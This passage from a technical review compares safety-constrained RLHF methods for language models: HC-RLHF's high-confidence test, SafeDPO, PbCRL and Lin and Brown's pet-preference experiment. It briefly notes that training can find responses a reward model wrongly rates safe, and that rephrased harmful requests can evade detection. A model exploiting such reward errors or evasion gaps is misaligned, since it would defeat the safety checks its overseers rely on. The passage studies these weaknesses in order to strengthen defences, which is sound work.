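Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the trained model really meets its constraint. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains on the rest and then measures the learned cost of the model's responses to the unused prompts. If $\bar C$ is the mean cost of $m$ responses and $s$ their standard deviation, the model passes a budget of 0 when

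$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\le0,$$

where $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the base model.

Training uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint so that the model is likely to pass. It requires the mean cost plus $K$ standard deviations to stay within the budget, where

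$$K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

and $B$ is the number of samples in a training batch. The factors 4 and 2 are settings that Chittepu and colleagues found to work well. Suppose $\delta=0.1$, the standard deviation is 5, a batch has 64 samples and the test has 4,000. Then $K$ is about 0.69, so training aims for a mean cost of −3.4 or lower, while the test requires only about −0.1. A model that meets the training target has plenty of room to spare.

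Under the theorem, the chance of returning a model whose average learned cost is over budget is at most $\delta$. The theorem assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if people rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. The guarantee covers the trained model, whereas Haroon and Fleming's certificate covers the training data. Testing a trained model this way is much easier for a chatbot than for a robot, because a developer can generate thousands of responses without showing them to anyone.

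A more basic weakness is that the learned cost has no fixed zero point, because Chittepu and colleagues leave out the loss on safety labels and fit the cost model to comparisons alone. An average learned cost below 0 therefore needn't mean that the responses are safe. The guarantee would be clearer if people labeled the responses to the unused prompts and the test were applied to the share they called unsafe.

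In the main check of the theorem, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times with $\delta=0.1$. Every model passed the test and was within budget on a larger held-out set. With no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which fits the theorem. But none of the models was unsafe, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the test would reject one that was. In a separate experiment with one run per budget, HC-RLHF met all five budgets from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

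GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts, with each method applied to a model with 3 billion parameters. It preferred HC-RLHF for helpfulness on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF on 30. For harmlessness, HC-RLHF led 46 to 29, with 25 ties, but this lead could be due to chance.

### Training directly on safety labels

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops both the reward model and the cost model. It adapts direct preference optimisation, the method behind PREFINE, and uses a preference and two binary safety labels for each pair of responses. SafeDPO reverses the preference when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe (*BSO*, 2026). In the serial-killer example, the refusal becomes the preferred response even if the annotator found the detailed answer more helpful.

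SafeDPO also adds a margin $\mu$ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Let $\Delta$ be the increase in the safe response's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same increase for the unsafe response. The loss is then

$$-\log g(\beta\Delta-\mu).$$

Like PbCRL's dead zone, the margin makes training push the two responses further apart. *BSO* calls the margin a heuristic that doesn't follow from the original constrained problem, while Kim and colleagues report that it leaves the theoretical optimum unchanged.

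Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on models with up to 13 billion parameters. According to a summary of *SafeDPO*, 96.87% of responses were harmless on a benchmark built from data like Safe RLHF's, and training was 25 times as fast as Safe RLHF. These are strong results for a simple method. However, Kim and colleagues say in their slides that strict safety comes "at the cost of conservativeness", and users can't relax the rule by setting a budget for harm. SafeDPO removes the cost model but still needs a separate safety signal, since someone has to label responses as safe or unsafe.

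### PbCRL on a small language model

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, using the Safe RLHF data. They compared PbCRL with other methods, including RLSF and plain PPO, which has no cost constraint. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses.

| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Average learned reward | Average learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
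| PPO | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

PbCRL leads on every measure, but the size of its safety advantage is unclear. Its harmlessness win rate is 5.6 points higher than Safe RLHF's, while its average learned cost is only 0.06 lower. If the judge saw fewer than about 400 independent prompts per method, chance alone could easily explain that gap in win rate. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

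The proposed explanation for the dead zone, that one accident leads to others, also fits language models less well. Here, each response receives a single cost and the episode ends, so accidents can't accumulate in the same way. Some responses may still be far more harmful than others, but showing this would need separate evidence.

### Mixed preferences about pets

All the methods so far rely on separate safety judgements. Lin and Brown tried mixed preferences on a very small language task. The only prompt asks for a few words about a kind of pet, and the responses are about birds (category A), dogs (B) or cats (C). Unsafe versions add a toxic or offensive statement to an ordinary response. The agent sees two responses and picks one.

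The training data consist of 5,000 synthetic pairs. One simulated user supplies 80% of the answers and ranks the categories A, B, C, while the other supplies 20% and ranks them C, B, A. Both always prefer a safe response to a harmful one. The two new tasks use rankings that neither user has: B, A, C and C, A, B. They reward the agent for choosing the higher-ranked category, even if the response is harmful.

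The method learns a reward $r(y,z')$ for each response $y$ and latent value $z'$, much as Safe-VPL does. The "skills" here are different ways of scoring responses. A high-level policy selects a $z'$ based on the two responses, and the agent then tends to choose the response with the higher reward under that $z'$.

Half the test pairs contain two safe responses, and the other half contain one safe and one harmful response. The harmful response has the higher task ranking in half of these mixed pairs. An agent that ignores safety and always picks the higher-ranked response therefore earns a reward of 1 but picks a harmful response a quarter of the time. An agent that always picks a safe response can match the task ranking on all the safe pairs but only half the mixed pairs, so it earns at most $0.5+0.25=0.75$.

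| Agent | Task reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible if safety is ignored (calculated) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Trained only on the task reward | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Reward combination, $\omega=0.25$ | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Best possible without harm (calculated) | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Lin and Brown's method | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Safe, but follows the majority's taste (calculated) | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Safety in this task therefore requires the drop in reward from 0.95 to 0.75, so the method did as well as any safe agent could. Reward combination with a weight of 0.75 was also safe but lost more task reward. Lin and Brown report only these two weights, so a weight between them might have done better.

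The new task is easier than it looks because the two users have exactly opposite rankings. For any two categories, one of the users ranks the pair as the new task requires, so the high-level policy only has to pick the right user for each pair. For example, it can use the minority's scores to prefer B to A and the majority's to prefer A to C. If both users had preferred dogs to cats, the learned scores would probably have favoured dogs for every latent value, and a new task that favoured cats would have been much harder.

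### Choosing a response and writing one

In the pet test, the agent chooses between two fixed responses, at least one of which is always safe. It never has to write a safe response itself, and it can't write a new harmful one. A language model, by contrast, writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens. Training searches this space for high scores, so it can find responses that the reward model wrongly rates as safe. The agent in the pet test has almost no opportunity to exploit such errors.

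The harm is also unusually easy to recognise, because it is an offensive statement attached to an otherwise normal sentence about pets. In real conversations, harm often depends on the request. Instructions for mixing two chemicals may be a fine answer to one question and a dangerous answer to another. The test uses a single prompt, so it can't show whether the method learns this difference or holds up when users deliberately try to get harmful answers.

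Lin and Brown's robotics method would also have a harder version of the switching problem if it chose a new skill for each token. One skill might begin an answer with "Here are the steps", which it would have followed with a harmless procedure, and another might continue with a dangerous one. Choosing one skill for the whole response would avoid this but reduce flexibility, as longer switching intervals do for robots.
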